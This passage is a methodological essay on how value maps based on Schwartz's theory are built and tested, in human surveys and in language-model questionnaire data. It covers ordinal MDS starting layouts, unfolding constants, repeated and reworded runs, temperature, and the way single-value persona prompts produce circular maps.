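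Ordinal MDS can remove even that sign. Many programs allow tied dissimilarities to correspond to different distances on the map. If all dissimilarities are tied, every layout fits perfectly, so a program that starts from the theoretical circle stops there with a Stress of 0. In practice, the dissimilarities are unlikely to all be tied, and the chance differences in the example would move the points. But when the data only weakly determine the map, starting from the theoretical circle can still leave it closer to the theory than the data justify. This would also inflate Tucker's phi when the finished map is compared with the theoretical circle.

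The theoretical start can help the program avoid a poor solution and makes maps from different samples easier to compare. When the data determine the layout well, the program should reach much the same map from other sensible starts. Oeschger and colleagues used a theoretical start for their Swiss and British sample, and at least one leaderboard of language models does so too. Taken as a whole, the evidence for Schwartz's theory doesn't depend on this practice. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*, Groenen and Borg (2013) note that Schwartz never forced his theory onto an MDS solution, although methods for doing so had existed since the early 1980s.

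Unfolding is even more sensitive to the initial layout. Heiser and de Leeuw report in *Metric Multidimensional Unfolding* that the program can usually stop at any of a very large number of layouts, so they devote much of their attention to calculating a good initial one.

### The constant in unfolding

In unfolding, each target distance is a constant, normally the top of the response scale, minus the rating. Borg and Bardi warn that a larger constant makes the target distances more similar in relative terms. The solution then approaches a trivial one in which all the people are close together at the centre and the values form a ring around them.

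In the first example, with four invented people, raising the constant from 6 to 100 changes person A's target distances from 0, 1 and 5 to 94, 95 and 99. With a constant of 6, a map with all four people at one point and all three values on a circle around them, at whatever radius fits best, has a Stress of 0.63, which is very poor. With a constant of 100, the same map has a Stress of 0.018, better than the customary 0.025 for an excellent fit. Reordering the values around the circle would not change the fit, because every value is equally far from every person.

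With centred ratings, the choice of constant is less obvious. Subtracting person A's 2, 1 and −3 from 2.33, the largest centred rating in that sample, gives 0.33, 1.33 and 5.33, while subtracting them from 6 gives 4, 5 and 9. Using 6 moves the solution part of the way towards the trivial ring. Borg and Bardi write that the earlier study of five samples subtracted centred ratings from the largest observed rating. If this means the largest raw rating, the constant was larger than necessary, and the roundness of those maps is weaker evidence than it appears.

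Their analysis of the raw ratings is a useful check because it used the top of the response scale instead of the larger constant. In three dimensions, at most 6% of the values' variance in any sample lay outside a single plane. Within that plane, the values formed a circle, largely in the predicted order. After rotation, the coordinates for the 69 British students of various subjects correlated at 0.964 with those from the earlier map of centred ratings. So the circle in these human samples doesn't depend on the larger constant.

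The same sample also shows that a significant fit does not guarantee a value circle. Borg and Bardi unfolded its raw ratings in only two dimensions and obtained a Stress of 0.170. This was significantly better than chance in a permutation test, but the map showed no value circle.

### Testing the order

Roundness and low Stress are weak evidence for Schwartz's theory because maps can have both without any relevant structure in the ratings. The order of the values around the circle is a stronger test. Centring unrelated ratings, mapping equal distances and using a large unfolding constant don't favour any particular order. Only starting the map from the theoretical order can produce that order by itself, and the analyst can use a different start.

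If the ten values were placed at random around a ring, they would fall in the exact theoretical order once in 181,440 maps. Researchers often accept a looser match, in which values may change places within a broad region. If the four regions and hedonism must still follow each other in the correct order, the chance is 1 in 3,780. It rises further if the analyst may draw the borders between regions after seeing the map. Borg and Bardi judged the order by inspection, without a formal test.

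A formal test can use the correlations directly, without any map. For each of the 45 pairs of values, the researcher counts how many steps apart they are on the theoretical circle, from one for neighbours to five for opposites. Under the theory, correlations should fall as the number of steps rises. To see how often chance would produce an equally strong trend, the researcher shuffles the names of the values many times and repeats the calculation. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which the trend is at least as strong as in the real data. Shuffling the names is better than shuffling the 45 correlations separately, because each value appears in nine pairs, so the correlations are not independent.

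This test uses no starting layout or unfolding constant, and its result doesn't change if centring lowers all the correlations by the same amount. Shuffling the names on a finished map would be less safe, because a program that started from the theoretical circle could produce the theoretical order from structureless data, and that order would then come out as highly significant. A significant trend also doesn't prove the whole circle. Two opposing clusters, one of self-transcendence values and one of self-enhancement values, could produce the trend even if the remaining values were in the wrong places, so the researcher still has to check the order within and between regions.

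A useful control for the map is to run random ratings through the same analysis, with the same numbers of respondents and values, the same centring and the same starting configuration. Repeating this several hundred times shows how much Stress the procedure produces from noise and how closely the resulting maps resemble the theory. Spence and Ogilvie published a table of expected Stress for random rankings in 1973, but a table can't reproduce the settings of a particular study. Doing better than random data is a low standard, because data with almost any structure will meet it. Buja and colleagues mention that other researchers have criticised comparisons with random rankings.

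Random starts show whether the data determine the order of the values. The analyst runs the program from, say, 100 random layouts and a Torgerson start, then compares the solutions with the lowest Stress. If they agree after a Procrustes comparison, the starting layout matters little. If maps with nearly the same Stress order the values differently, none of those orders is a finding, including the one that matches Schwartz. The analyst can safely add a theoretical start if they keep its solution only when no other start gives lower Stress.

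Researchers can check the remaining choice, whether to centre the ratings, by comparing the results from raw and centred ratings. If the order holds in both, the dispute over response style doesn't affect it. If the order appears only after centring, centring may have removed a bias that hid it or may have created it, and researchers need separate evidence of response style to decide which. None of these controls can show where an order in the ratings came from, which matters when, for example, each persona prompt describes a person by a single value.

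## One model asked many times, with the same or reworded questions

The simplest way to get several rows of data from one language model is to give it the questionnaire several times. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the runs can differ. Researchers can also reword the questions between runs. Both methods measure the model's average profile well, without asking it to imitate a described person. The correlations between values may be meaningless, depending on whether the model's input includes its earlier answers and whether a new wording applies to the whole questionnaire or only to one item.

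### Chance variation between runs

The model's rating of item i in run r can be written as

xᵢᵣ = μᵢ + eᵢᵣ,

where μᵢ is the average rating the model would give over endlessly many runs and eᵢᵣ is the chance deviation in this run. The averages make up the model's profile. They are the same in every run, so they don't affect the correlations. A map based on repeated runs is therefore a map of the chance deviations.

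If the researcher sends each item in a separate request, the model can't see its other answers, so a chance 6 instead of the usual 5 on one item doesn't affect the others. The deviations are independent, so the expected correlation between any two items is zero. With n runs, the observed correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten runs and 0.06 for 300. Mapping them produces the kind of ring that equal dissimilarities give.

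The rows of such a table are also arbitrary. The 17th answer to one item and the 17th answer to another share only a row number, so shuffling any column would give an equally valid table. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) gives an example with two yes/no questions. In one population, half the people answer yes to both questions and half answer no to both. In another, half answer yes only to the first question and half answer yes only to the second. Each question gets 50% yes in both populations, but the correlation between the answers is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second. Separate requests supply only the percentages for each question, so they can't distinguish between the two populations.

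### Answers that share a context

If the model answers all the items in one prompt, the deviations may not be independent, because it gives its ratings in sequence and each depends partly on the earlier ones. Suppose half of any deviation on the first item carries over to the second, so that e₂ = 0.5e₁ + u, where u is new chance variation with the same variance as e₁. Across runs, the two items then correlate at 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45, even though the model's average ratings haven't changed.

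Hyland, Newsham and Prince, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, compared the two procedures directly. They gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in five formats, with 300 runs of each. For each value they calculated Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the items for one value rise and fall together. For k items,

α = k/(k − 1) · (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the items' total).

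Alpha is 0 if the items are uncorrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the item variances, and 1 if the items always rise and fall by the same amounts. Hyland and his co-authors counted 0.60 as acceptable. The table's last column gives the mean rating for societal security on a scale that, judging by the paper's scores, lies between 0 and 5.

| Format | Values with alpha of at least 0.60 | Alpha for achievement | Mean for security (societal) |
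|---|---|---|---|
| Each item in a separate request | 0 of 19 | 0.05 | 1.71 |
| All items in one prompt, standard order | 16 of 19 | 0.85 | 2.79 |
| All items in one prompt, shuffled | 13 of 19 | 0.55 | 3.07 |
| One item at a time in one conversation, standard order | 15 of 19 | 0.94 | 4.28 |
| One item at a time in one conversation, shuffled | 15 of 19 | 0.75 | 3.37 |

With separate requests, the alphas ranged from −0.14 to 0.13. For three unrelated items and 300 runs, alpha would have a standard deviation of about 0.10 by chance, so this range is what we would expect if the answers were independent.

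Hyland and colleagues conclude that some surrounding context is important for coherent reasoning about values, and they chose the single prompt in standard order for their later experiments partly because of its alphas. But an alpha of zero across runs doesn't mean the answers are incoherent. A model that rated all three achievement items 4 in every separate request would be as coherent as possible, and its alpha would be undefined. Constant ratings like these occurred in the conversational format, where GPT-4o-mini gave the top rating to all three tolerance items in all 300 runs. Across runs of one model, alpha measures how far chance deviations spread from one item to the others, so choosing a format for its high alphas favours formats in which these deviations spread most.

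The spread could still contain information about values. The model may have learned from human writing that people who want success also want to impress others, so after rating one such item highly, it tends to rate the next one highly too. The correlations would then show which answers the model tends to give together. Alternatively, another 5 may become more likely after several 5s, whatever the item is about. That would raise all the correlations alike, and centring would largely remove the effect. The test of the theoretical order described earlier can distinguish between these explanations, but alpha can't.

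Shuffling the items lowered many of the alphas. The researchers take this as a sign that related items should stand together, but the standard order of the PVQ-RR also spreads the three items for each value across the questionnaire. In a fixed order, each item follows the same earlier items in every run, so any carry-over from them repeats. Shuffling changes what comes before each item, which adds variation.

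*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) uses separate sessions to test whether a model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour. If the two agree only within one session, the model may be acting consistently because its answers are still in its context. Agreement across separate sessions would suggest a more stable tendency. Correlations between items across identical runs would have to disappear under such a test, because asking each item in a separate request removes the only link between their chance deviations.

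### What temperature changes

Before producing a word, a model gives each candidate a score z. Temperature, T, determines how these scores become probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a 90% chance of rating an item 5 and a 5% chance each of rating it 4 or 6. At temperature 2, those chances become 68% and 16% each, so the standard deviation of the ratings rises from 0.32 to 0.57. At temperature 0.5, the model answers 5 more than 99% of the time.

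If each item has its own request, the answers are independent at every temperature. A higher temperature increases the spread of answers to each item but leaves the expected covariance between items at zero. Correlations that were undefined because the answers didn't vary can then be calculated, and the researcher can draw a map that was impossible before. But the map contains no more information about how the values relate. If the items share a context, a higher temperature also creates more deviations for later answers to follow, so the covariances may grow.

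For GPT-4o-mini, with all items in one prompt, the average standard deviation rose with temperature, from 0.41 at 0.5 to 0.47 at 0.7, 0.53 at 1 and 0.63 at 1.5. These figures seem to describe single answers rather than scores averaged over the three items for a value. The average of three independent answers on a six-point scale can't have a standard deviation above about 1.5, but the paper reports 1.65 for the value "face" with separate requests. So part of the reported spread comes from fixed differences between items that measure the same value, and would remain even if every run were identical.

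Temperature can also shift the averages near the ends of the scale, where deviations can go in only one direction. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 significantly changed only two of GPT-4o-mini's 19 values, universalism (concern) and universalism (tolerance), which both fell from almost the maximum. Averages in the middle of the scale can shift too, because a lower temperature favours the most likely answer. This moves the average if the other answers lie mostly on one side of that answer. At 0.5, eight of the 19 values differed significantly from those at temperature 1, including achievement and security (societal), which both average about 3 on the scale from 0 to 5. In a different task, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found no significant differences in how often four models selected each value at three temperatures. The chi-squared statistics were between 1.1 and 5.9, below the roughly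 29 needed for significance.

Users can no longer set the temperature of many leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they have turned off reasoning, the text a model works through before it answers. Developers can turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets a non-default temperature. In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, the software developer Simon Willison notes that this model no longer supports the setting either. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) still mention requests with a non-default temperature for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can choose any temperature.

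With many of the newest closed models, researchers have to accept whatever variation the default settings produce. Reasoning may also introduce another shared context. If a model reasons about the whole questionnaire before it answers, chance differences in that reasoning can affect many ratings at once.

### Four chatbots with ten trials each

In August 2023, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced (*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, 2024). They told each chatbot that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style and asked how well each statement reflected that style. Each chatbot completed the whole questionnaire only ten times, in separate browser tabs and at its default settings.

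When the researchers then pooled the 40 trials, alpha for the ten original values ranged from 0.74 for tradition to 0.97 for stimulation. They also correlated the values with each other and ran a factor analysis for each value to test whether its items behave like measures of one thing. The factor model for benevolence didn't converge, and three values had too few items for a test of fit, but most of the others fit acceptably. The researchers concluded that the data had construct validity, meaning the questionnaire measured what it was supposed to measure.

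The 40 trials mix differences between four chatbots with variation between runs, and the differences between chatbots were large. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues looked for the combination of values that best separated the chatbots and found a canonical correlation of 0.958, so 92% of the variance in that combination (0.958 squared) lay between chatbots. For differences between chatbots, the sample size is closer to four than to 40. With four independent respondents, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and the largest in the published table is 0.78. A high alpha in these data may also mean only that a chatbot with a high average on one item for a value has a high average on the others.

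The correlations also fit the value circle only loosely. The average correlation is 0.11 between neighbouring values, −0.11, −0.07 and −0.15 at increasing distances, and −0.31 between opposites. Power and achievement are neighbours, yet correlate at −0.07. The researchers list the correlation of −0.55 between benevolence and conformity among the results that resemble Schwartz's model, but these two values are close on the circle, with only humility between them.

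The evidence is better for average profiles. If single answers have a standard deviation of about 0.5, the mean of ten trials has a standard error of about 0.16, which is precise enough to detect large differences between chatbots and people. All four chatbots rated universalism higher than the median of the 49 cultural groups and rated achievement, face and power lower. In two dilemmas from mental health care, they chose universalism over power and self-direction over tradition in all 80 trials.

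Detecting small differences takes more runs. Hyland and colleagues found that the averages for GPT-4o-mini settled after 150 to 200 runs and that standard errors were below 0.03 at about 300. Ten trials are far too few to estimate correlations within a single chatbot, because even if the true correlation were zero, the observed one could easily lie anywhere between −0.63 and 0.63.

### Rewording the whole questionnaire or single items

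Rewording can produce variation even in a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Some changes apply to the whole questionnaire, such as new instructions, a reversed list of answer options or a translation into Spanish. The answers to the Spanish version belong together, so they can form one row of data. If the translation makes the model rate tradition and conformity higher, both values rise in that row, which contributes to a positive correlation between them. This correlation reflects a real effect of the translation.

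Researchers can instead paraphrase each item separately. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) lists five wordings of a personality item, including "Is talkative", "Has a lot to say" and "Is often chatting". A second item would have its own five wordings, and only the order of the lists would link the third wording of one item to the third wording of the other.

Suppose a model rates four paraphrases of item A at 5, 5, 6 and 4, and four paraphrases of item B at 2, 3, 2 and 3. The means are 5 and 2.5. The deviations are 0, 0, 1 and −1 for A and −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for B. Their products add up to −1 and the squared deviations add up to 2 and 1, so the correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71. If the researcher had listed B's paraphrases in a different order, with ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 2, the products would add up to 1 and the correlation would be about 0.71.

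| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | |
| Item B, first order | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −0.71 |
| Item B, second order | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.71 |

The model's answers are identical in both cases. B's ratings can appear in six orders, of which two give a correlation of −0.71, two give 0 and two give 0.71. The average over all orders is zero, whatever the ratings. With 57 items and five paraphrases of each, there are about 10¹¹⁶ ways to line up the paraphrases, and each gives a table with the same means and standard deviations.

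Robustness studies pair rewordings of different questions arbitrarily. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tests models on rewordings of standard exam-style questions, and one of its test sets might combine the first paraphrase of one question with the third paraphrase of another. This is harmless because the study needs only the overall score for each set. A map of values, however, needs the correlations between answers to different questions, and these depend on which paraphrases are paired.

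Researchers can make each row meaningful by wording all the items in a version according to one rule, for example by writing every item of version 3 in formal English. To test whether the pairing matters, they can shuffle the paraphrases within each item many times and recalculate the correlations. If the original correlations look like the shuffled ones, the rows contain no information about how the values relate.

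### How much rewording changes the answers

Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the PVQ-40, an older 40-item version of the questionnaire. They used another model to help write five paraphrases of each item, and also made four versions with spelling errors and three with altered answer options. They gave every version to each model ten times. The table shows the flip rate, the share of items on which a model changed its answer at least once in ten identical runs.

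| Model | Original items | Paraphrases | Spelling errors | Altered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 78.5% | 78.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The flip rate makes models look less stable than they are, because an item counts as flipped if even one answer in ten is unusual. If a model departed from its usual answer 7% of the time on every item, about half of the items would flip. The rates also depend on the task. GLM4-9B flipped on every questionnaire item but on none of 1,613 scenarios in which it had to choose between two actions. Du and colleagues suggest that the number of answer options explains part of this difference.

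Mistral-7B never changed its answer to an identical prompt. Repeating the original questionnaire would therefore make it look perfectly reliable, but would leave all correlations undefined because its answers would not vary. After small changes to the prompt, its answer matched its usual answer to the original only 20.51% of the time, compared with 17% for choosing one of six options at random. Some of the changes swapped the content or order of the options, so a model that kept choosing the same position could appear to change its answer.

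Other studies found more stability, mostly in larger models. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, each model's value profiles from questionnaires in different languages correlated at 0.954 or higher, and at 0.991 for Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred values from choices in medical cases. The choices were stable under superficial rewording but changed when the researchers reversed the values in a case. In a further check, all ten models had a median entropy of zero, meaning that in a typical case every repetition produced the same choice.

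Two profiles can correlate highly even when particular scores change. Hyland and colleagues compared gender-neutral items with all-feminine and all-masculine versions. The feminine version significantly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores on eight of 19 values, and the masculine version changed five. Both lowered the score for power (dominance), so the effect doesn't simply follow a stereotype about men and women. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models two wordings of the Political Compass, a test of political attitudes, in three languages. Answers to the two wordings correlated at 0.79 to 0.97. But the difference in GPT-3.5's economic score between two language versions was 2.125 points with the first wording and −0.031 with the paraphrase.

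*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that a model's measured values are reliable only if its answers don't change drastically when a question is reworded but keeps its meaning. By this standard, variation between paraphrases is measurement error. A value map built from paraphrases uses this variation as its data, so there is less to map when a model is more reliable.

### Which part of the variance could stand for a respondent

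The different sources of variation can be separated if every version covers the whole questionnaire and the model completes each one several times. The rating of item i in run r of version v is then

xᵢᵥᵣ = μ + aᵢ + bᵥ + cᵢᵥ + dᵥᵣ + eᵢᵥᵣ,

where μ is the overall mean. The table explains the other terms.

| Component | What it describes | Effect on correlations across rows |
|---|---|---|
| Item (a) | The model's average profile | None, because it is the same in every row |
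| Version (b) | How much a version raises or lowers all ratings | Raises all correlations, but centring removes it |
| Item by version (c) | How a version changes the profile | Can create a pattern of correlations |
| Run (d) | How much a run raises or lowers all ratings | Raises all correlations, but centring removes it |
| Residual (e) | Remaining chance variation in each answer | Averages zero with separate requests, but can create a pattern in a shared context |

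Where a human survey has people, this design has versions of the questionnaire. In a human survey, the map after centring depends on the item-by-person part, which describes how each person's profile departs from the average profile. The item-by-version part is the closest counterpart because it also belongs to a whole row. A version can therefore stand for a respondent in the calculation, but the questionnaire is what changes from row to row. The model appears in the item component, as a single respondent with one profile.

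Running each version many times doesn't add respondents in this sense. Five versions with ten runs each give 50 rows but only five item-by-version patterns. If the researcher paraphrases each item separately, no version covers all the items, so wording effects act as unrelated noise. If the items share a context, the residuals of answers from the same run can be correlated, which is the closest these designs come to the within-person states described earlier.

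The same decomposition is well suited to measuring the reliability of a profile. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a generalisability coefficient, which gives the share of variance that belongs to what the researcher wants to measure. That study compares several models. For the profile of one model, the corresponding formula is

G = σ²ₐ / (σ²ₐ + σ²𝒸/nᵥ + σ²ₑ/(nᵥnᵣ)),

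where σ²ₐ, σ²𝒸 and σ²ₑ are the variances of the item, item-by-version and residual parts, nᵥ is the number of versions, and nᵣ is the number of runs of each.

Suppose the three variances are 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1. Fifty runs of one version give G = 2.0/(2.0 + 0.3 + 0.002), or 0.87. Ten runs of each of five versions, also fifty in total, give 2.0/(2.0 + 0.06 + 0.002), or 0.97. With one version, even a million runs couldn't raise G above 0.87, because extra runs reduce only the residual. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about models that grade answers. Repeating a fixed prompt measures random variation in the model's output, but not the effect of wording the instruction differently, as another user might.

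This coefficient concerns the relative importance of the values, so shifts that affect all ratings alike don't count as error, though they would for a claim about the absolute level of the ratings. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) makes the same distinction by adding these shifts to the error term in a second coefficient. It also notes that designs with only one observation for each combination of conditions can't separate the most specific interaction from chance. For value profiles, researchers therefore need at least two runs per version to separate the item-by-version interaction from the residual.

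The main case for repeating and rewording questions is that none of these calculations requires a population of respondents. A researcher who wants to know whether a model rates universalism above power needs a precise average that holds across reasonable wordings. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) used rewording in this way to compare five models with 112 people. It asked about each value in eight wordings and averaged the answers. As a check, it also generated ten answers to each prompt, and it reports less than 5% variance. The temperature was only 0.2, though, so this check provides little evidence about higher settings. The average also doesn't show how much the answers differed across the eight wordings.

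Even when a language model gives stable answers, the ranking of its values can change with the statistical model used to produce it. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* reanalysed the medical choices with a different statistical model. The top value stayed the same for six of the 12 language models, and the complete order of the four values stayed the same for only two.

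## Personas defined by a single value

When researchers repeat or reword a questionnaire, all the rows in the table still reflect one profile. They can get different profiles by telling the model to answer as someone else, an instruction called a persona prompt. A value anchor is a very short persona prompt that describes the person only by one value they hold. In the main comparison of prompts, value anchors produced the maps closest to the human one. Trigonometry can be used to explain why, and to separate what the researchers put into these maps from what the models added.

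### Six models and five prompts

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the PVQ-RR to six models: GPT-4-0314, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2. Each model received all 57 items at once and answered them 300 times per prompt at each of two temperatures, 0 and 0.7. With five prompts, this produced about 18,000 completed questionnaires. The prompts differed mainly in what they said about the person.

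| Prompt | Addition to the instructions |
|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing |
| Value anchor | "Answer as a person that is", followed by a short text such as "obeying all rules and laws" |
| Demographic | A randomly drawn age, gender, occupation and hobby |
| Generated persona | Two or three sentences about an invented person, which the model had written itself |
| Names | A title and a surname, in 300 combinations from five ethnic groups |

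The anchor texts come from the Best-Worst Refined Values scale, another questionnaire for the same 19 values. They describe the same goals as the PVQ-RR items in different words.

For each set of 300 rows, the researchers correlated the values, drew an MDS map and superimposed it on the map for the 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The table gives the remaining mismatch, measured as the sum of squared distances between corresponding points, at temperature 0 and then at 0.7.

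| Model | Basic | Value anchor | Demographic | Generated persona | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.53, 0.74 | 0.25, 0.22 | 0.32, 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.42, 0.75 | 0.39, 0.28 | 0.71, 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80, 0.57 | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.60, 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61, 0.44 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.29, 0.22 | 0.37, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.44 |
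| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42, 0.82 | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.19, 0.16 | 0.39, 0.32 | 0.23, 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none, 0.64 | 0.16, 0.17 | none, 0.15 | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.23, 0.19 |

The value anchor gave the lowest or joint lowest mismatch in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin. Names did almost as well for Gemma 2 9B at temperature 0.7, and demographic details did slightly better for Gemma 2 27B.

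Rozen and colleagues also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the value-anchor maps and the human map. These match √(1 − d), where d is the mismatch, so they are the same result in another form. The formula also implies that the mismatch runs from 0 for identical maps to 1 for no agreement.

The paper gives p < 0.001 for these correlations without naming the test, and it doesn't report what mismatch random data would give. As a rough baseline, a map with the 19 values evenly spaced on a circle in random order has an average mismatch of about 1 − 1.5/18, or 0.92, with another such circle. Only about one random order in 20 gives a mismatch below 0.80. The value-anchor maps are far below that. Of the 11 basic maps, four are between 0.82 and 0.92 and a fifth is at 0.80, so these five are hard to tell from random orders.

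With the basic prompt at temperature 0, almost nothing makes a model's answers vary between runs. For Gemma 2 27B, some values had the same score in every run, which left their correlations undefined and made a map impossible. The other gap in the table is there because the model's answers to the demographic prompt were not in a usable format. An earlier preprint of the paper, *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Elidan and colleagues, 2024), says that half of the runs used the male version of the questionnaire and half the female version. If nothing else varied, a table of 300 rows would have only two distinct rows, and every correlation would be 1, −1 or undefined. Some of the basic maps at temperature 0 may therefore show little more than the effect of changing "he" to "she".

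### Asking the items together or one by one

Rozen and colleagues also presented the items one at a time to the two Llama models. In this format, the mismatch for the value anchor was 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B at both temperatures, compared with 0.18 and 0.16 when the model saw all the items at once. For Llama 3.1 70B it was 0.14 at both, compared with 0.10. The value anchor was the best prompt in both formats. However, the published one-at-a-time figures for the anchor, demographic and generated-persona prompts do not change with temperature, to two decimals, for either model. That is surprising for separate runs, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of temperature.

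In the published paper, the value rankings didn't differ significantly between the formats. The preprint had reported significant differences in some cases, such as with the basic prompt for Llama 3.1 70B.

Whether the items share a request should matter less here than it did for repeated runs of one prompt, where correlations between items disappear if each item has its own request. Even if a persona's 57 items were sent in 57 separate requests, each request would contain the same anchor. The anchor links the persona's answers, so the correlations between items don't depend on whether the model can see its earlier answers.

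### Average profiles under the anchors

The anchored models also ranked the values much as people do, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. An even set of anchors can't easily produce this ranking by itself, because some anchors raise a value and others lower it. These shifts largely cancel out when averaged over all the anchors, which leaves the model's baseline.

That baseline differs from the human average on some values. Universalism (nature) has a centred mean of −0.10 among people, but 0.98 for GPT-4 and 1.17 for Gemini 1.0 Pro with value anchors at temperature 0. Without a persona, GPT-4 ranked the values very differently from people. Conformity (rules) came first for GPT-4 and 16th for people, and benevolence (caring) came 18th for GPT-4 and first for people.

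### How one anchor moves the other values

To find out why the anchors work, Rozen and colleagues arranged each anchored profile in the order of the value circle, starting with the anchored value, and then averaged the profiles. As expected, the anchored value had the highest average score. Its neighbours scored almost as high, and scores fell with distance to their lowest point on the opposite side of the circle. The curve resembled a sine wave for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

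The prompt mentions only one value, so the model supplies the person's views on the other 18. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports a similar spillover in GPT-4o with different questions. Steering the model towards power also raised achievement by 0.49 and lowered universalism by 1.10. Several other pairs moved as Schwartz's theory predicts. For example, stimulation and hedonism moved together, while hedonism and tradition moved in opposite directions.

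Gemma 2 9B is an exception because its value-anchor maps were among the best in the study, with mismatches of 0.10 and 0.11. A good map therefore doesn't require an average curve shaped like a sine wave.

### Why falling scores produce a circle

Suppose each value i has an angle fᵢ on the circle and each anchor puts the persona at an angle t. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses a similar idealisation to detect values in texts. It places the 19 values at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, but treats this as a soft preference because real texts can express conflicting values together. If scores follow a cosine, which is a sine wave that starts at its peak, the persona's score for value i is

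xₜᵢ = cos(fᵢ − t).

The score is 1 for the anchored value, 0 a quarter of the way round and −1 on the opposite side. With three or more evenly spaced anchors, each value's mean score is 0. The covariance of two values over n anchors is then

(1/n) Σₜ cos(fᵢ − t) cos(fⱼ − t) = (1/2n) Σₜ [cos(fᵢ − fⱼ) + cos(fᵢ + fⱼ − 2t)].

The second cosine sums to zero because the anchors are evenly spaced. This leaves a covariance of ½cos(fᵢ − fⱼ). Each value has a variance of ½, so

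r = cos(fᵢ − fⱼ) and d = √(2 − 2r) = 2 sin(|fᵢ − fⱼ|/2),

where the angle between the two values is measured the shorter way round. This distance is the length of the straight line, or chord, between two points on a circle of radius 1. All 171 distances among the 19 values therefore fit on a flat map perfectly. The Stress is 0, and every value lies on the circle at its angle f.

Ratings of the four broad regions of the value circle are enough to show this. Each persona in the table rates its own region 6, the two neighbouring regions 4 and the opposite region 2.

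| Anchor | Self-transcendence | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Openness to change | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Self-enhancement | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Conservation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Neighbouring regions correlate at 0 and opposite regions at −1. The corresponding distances are 1.41 and 2, the side and diagonal of a square with its corners on a circle.

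The size of the spillover doesn't affect this result. If the ratings were 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9 instead of 6, 4 and 2, the correlations and the map would be the same. A fixed preference for one value across all personas wouldn't change the map either. Independent random variation in the answers pulls all the correlations towards zero, but if it affects every value equally, the order of the values stays the same. This may be why temperature changed the value-anchor mismatches by at most 0.02.

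### Anchors without spillover

Now suppose the model follows the instruction literally. It raises the anchored value by an amount a and leaves the others alone. With k values and one anchor for each, every value has a variance of a²(k − 1)/k² and every pair has a covariance of −a²/k², so

r = −1/(k − 1)

for all pairs. In the four-region table, this would mean replacing every 2 with a 4. Every correlation would then be −0.33 and every distance 1.63. As shown earlier, equal distances give a regular layout in which the order is arbitrary. For 19 values the correlation would be −0.06, the same as centring produces in unrelated ratings. An even set of anchors can therefore make a map look round, but it can't put the values in Schwartz's order.

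A little spillover between neighbouring values is enough to produce a human-like map. Suppose that with ten values, the model raises the anchored value by one point and its two neighbours by half a point each, and doesn't change the other seven. Values one step apart then correlate at 0.55, values two steps apart at −0.14 and all more distant ones at −0.36. The algebraic layout used for a Torgerson start places these ten values evenly on a circle in the right order, even though the model only linked each value to its neighbours and never lowered an opposing one. A human-like map is therefore weak evidence that the model represents conflict between values. The score curves are better evidence because they show whether opposing values fall.

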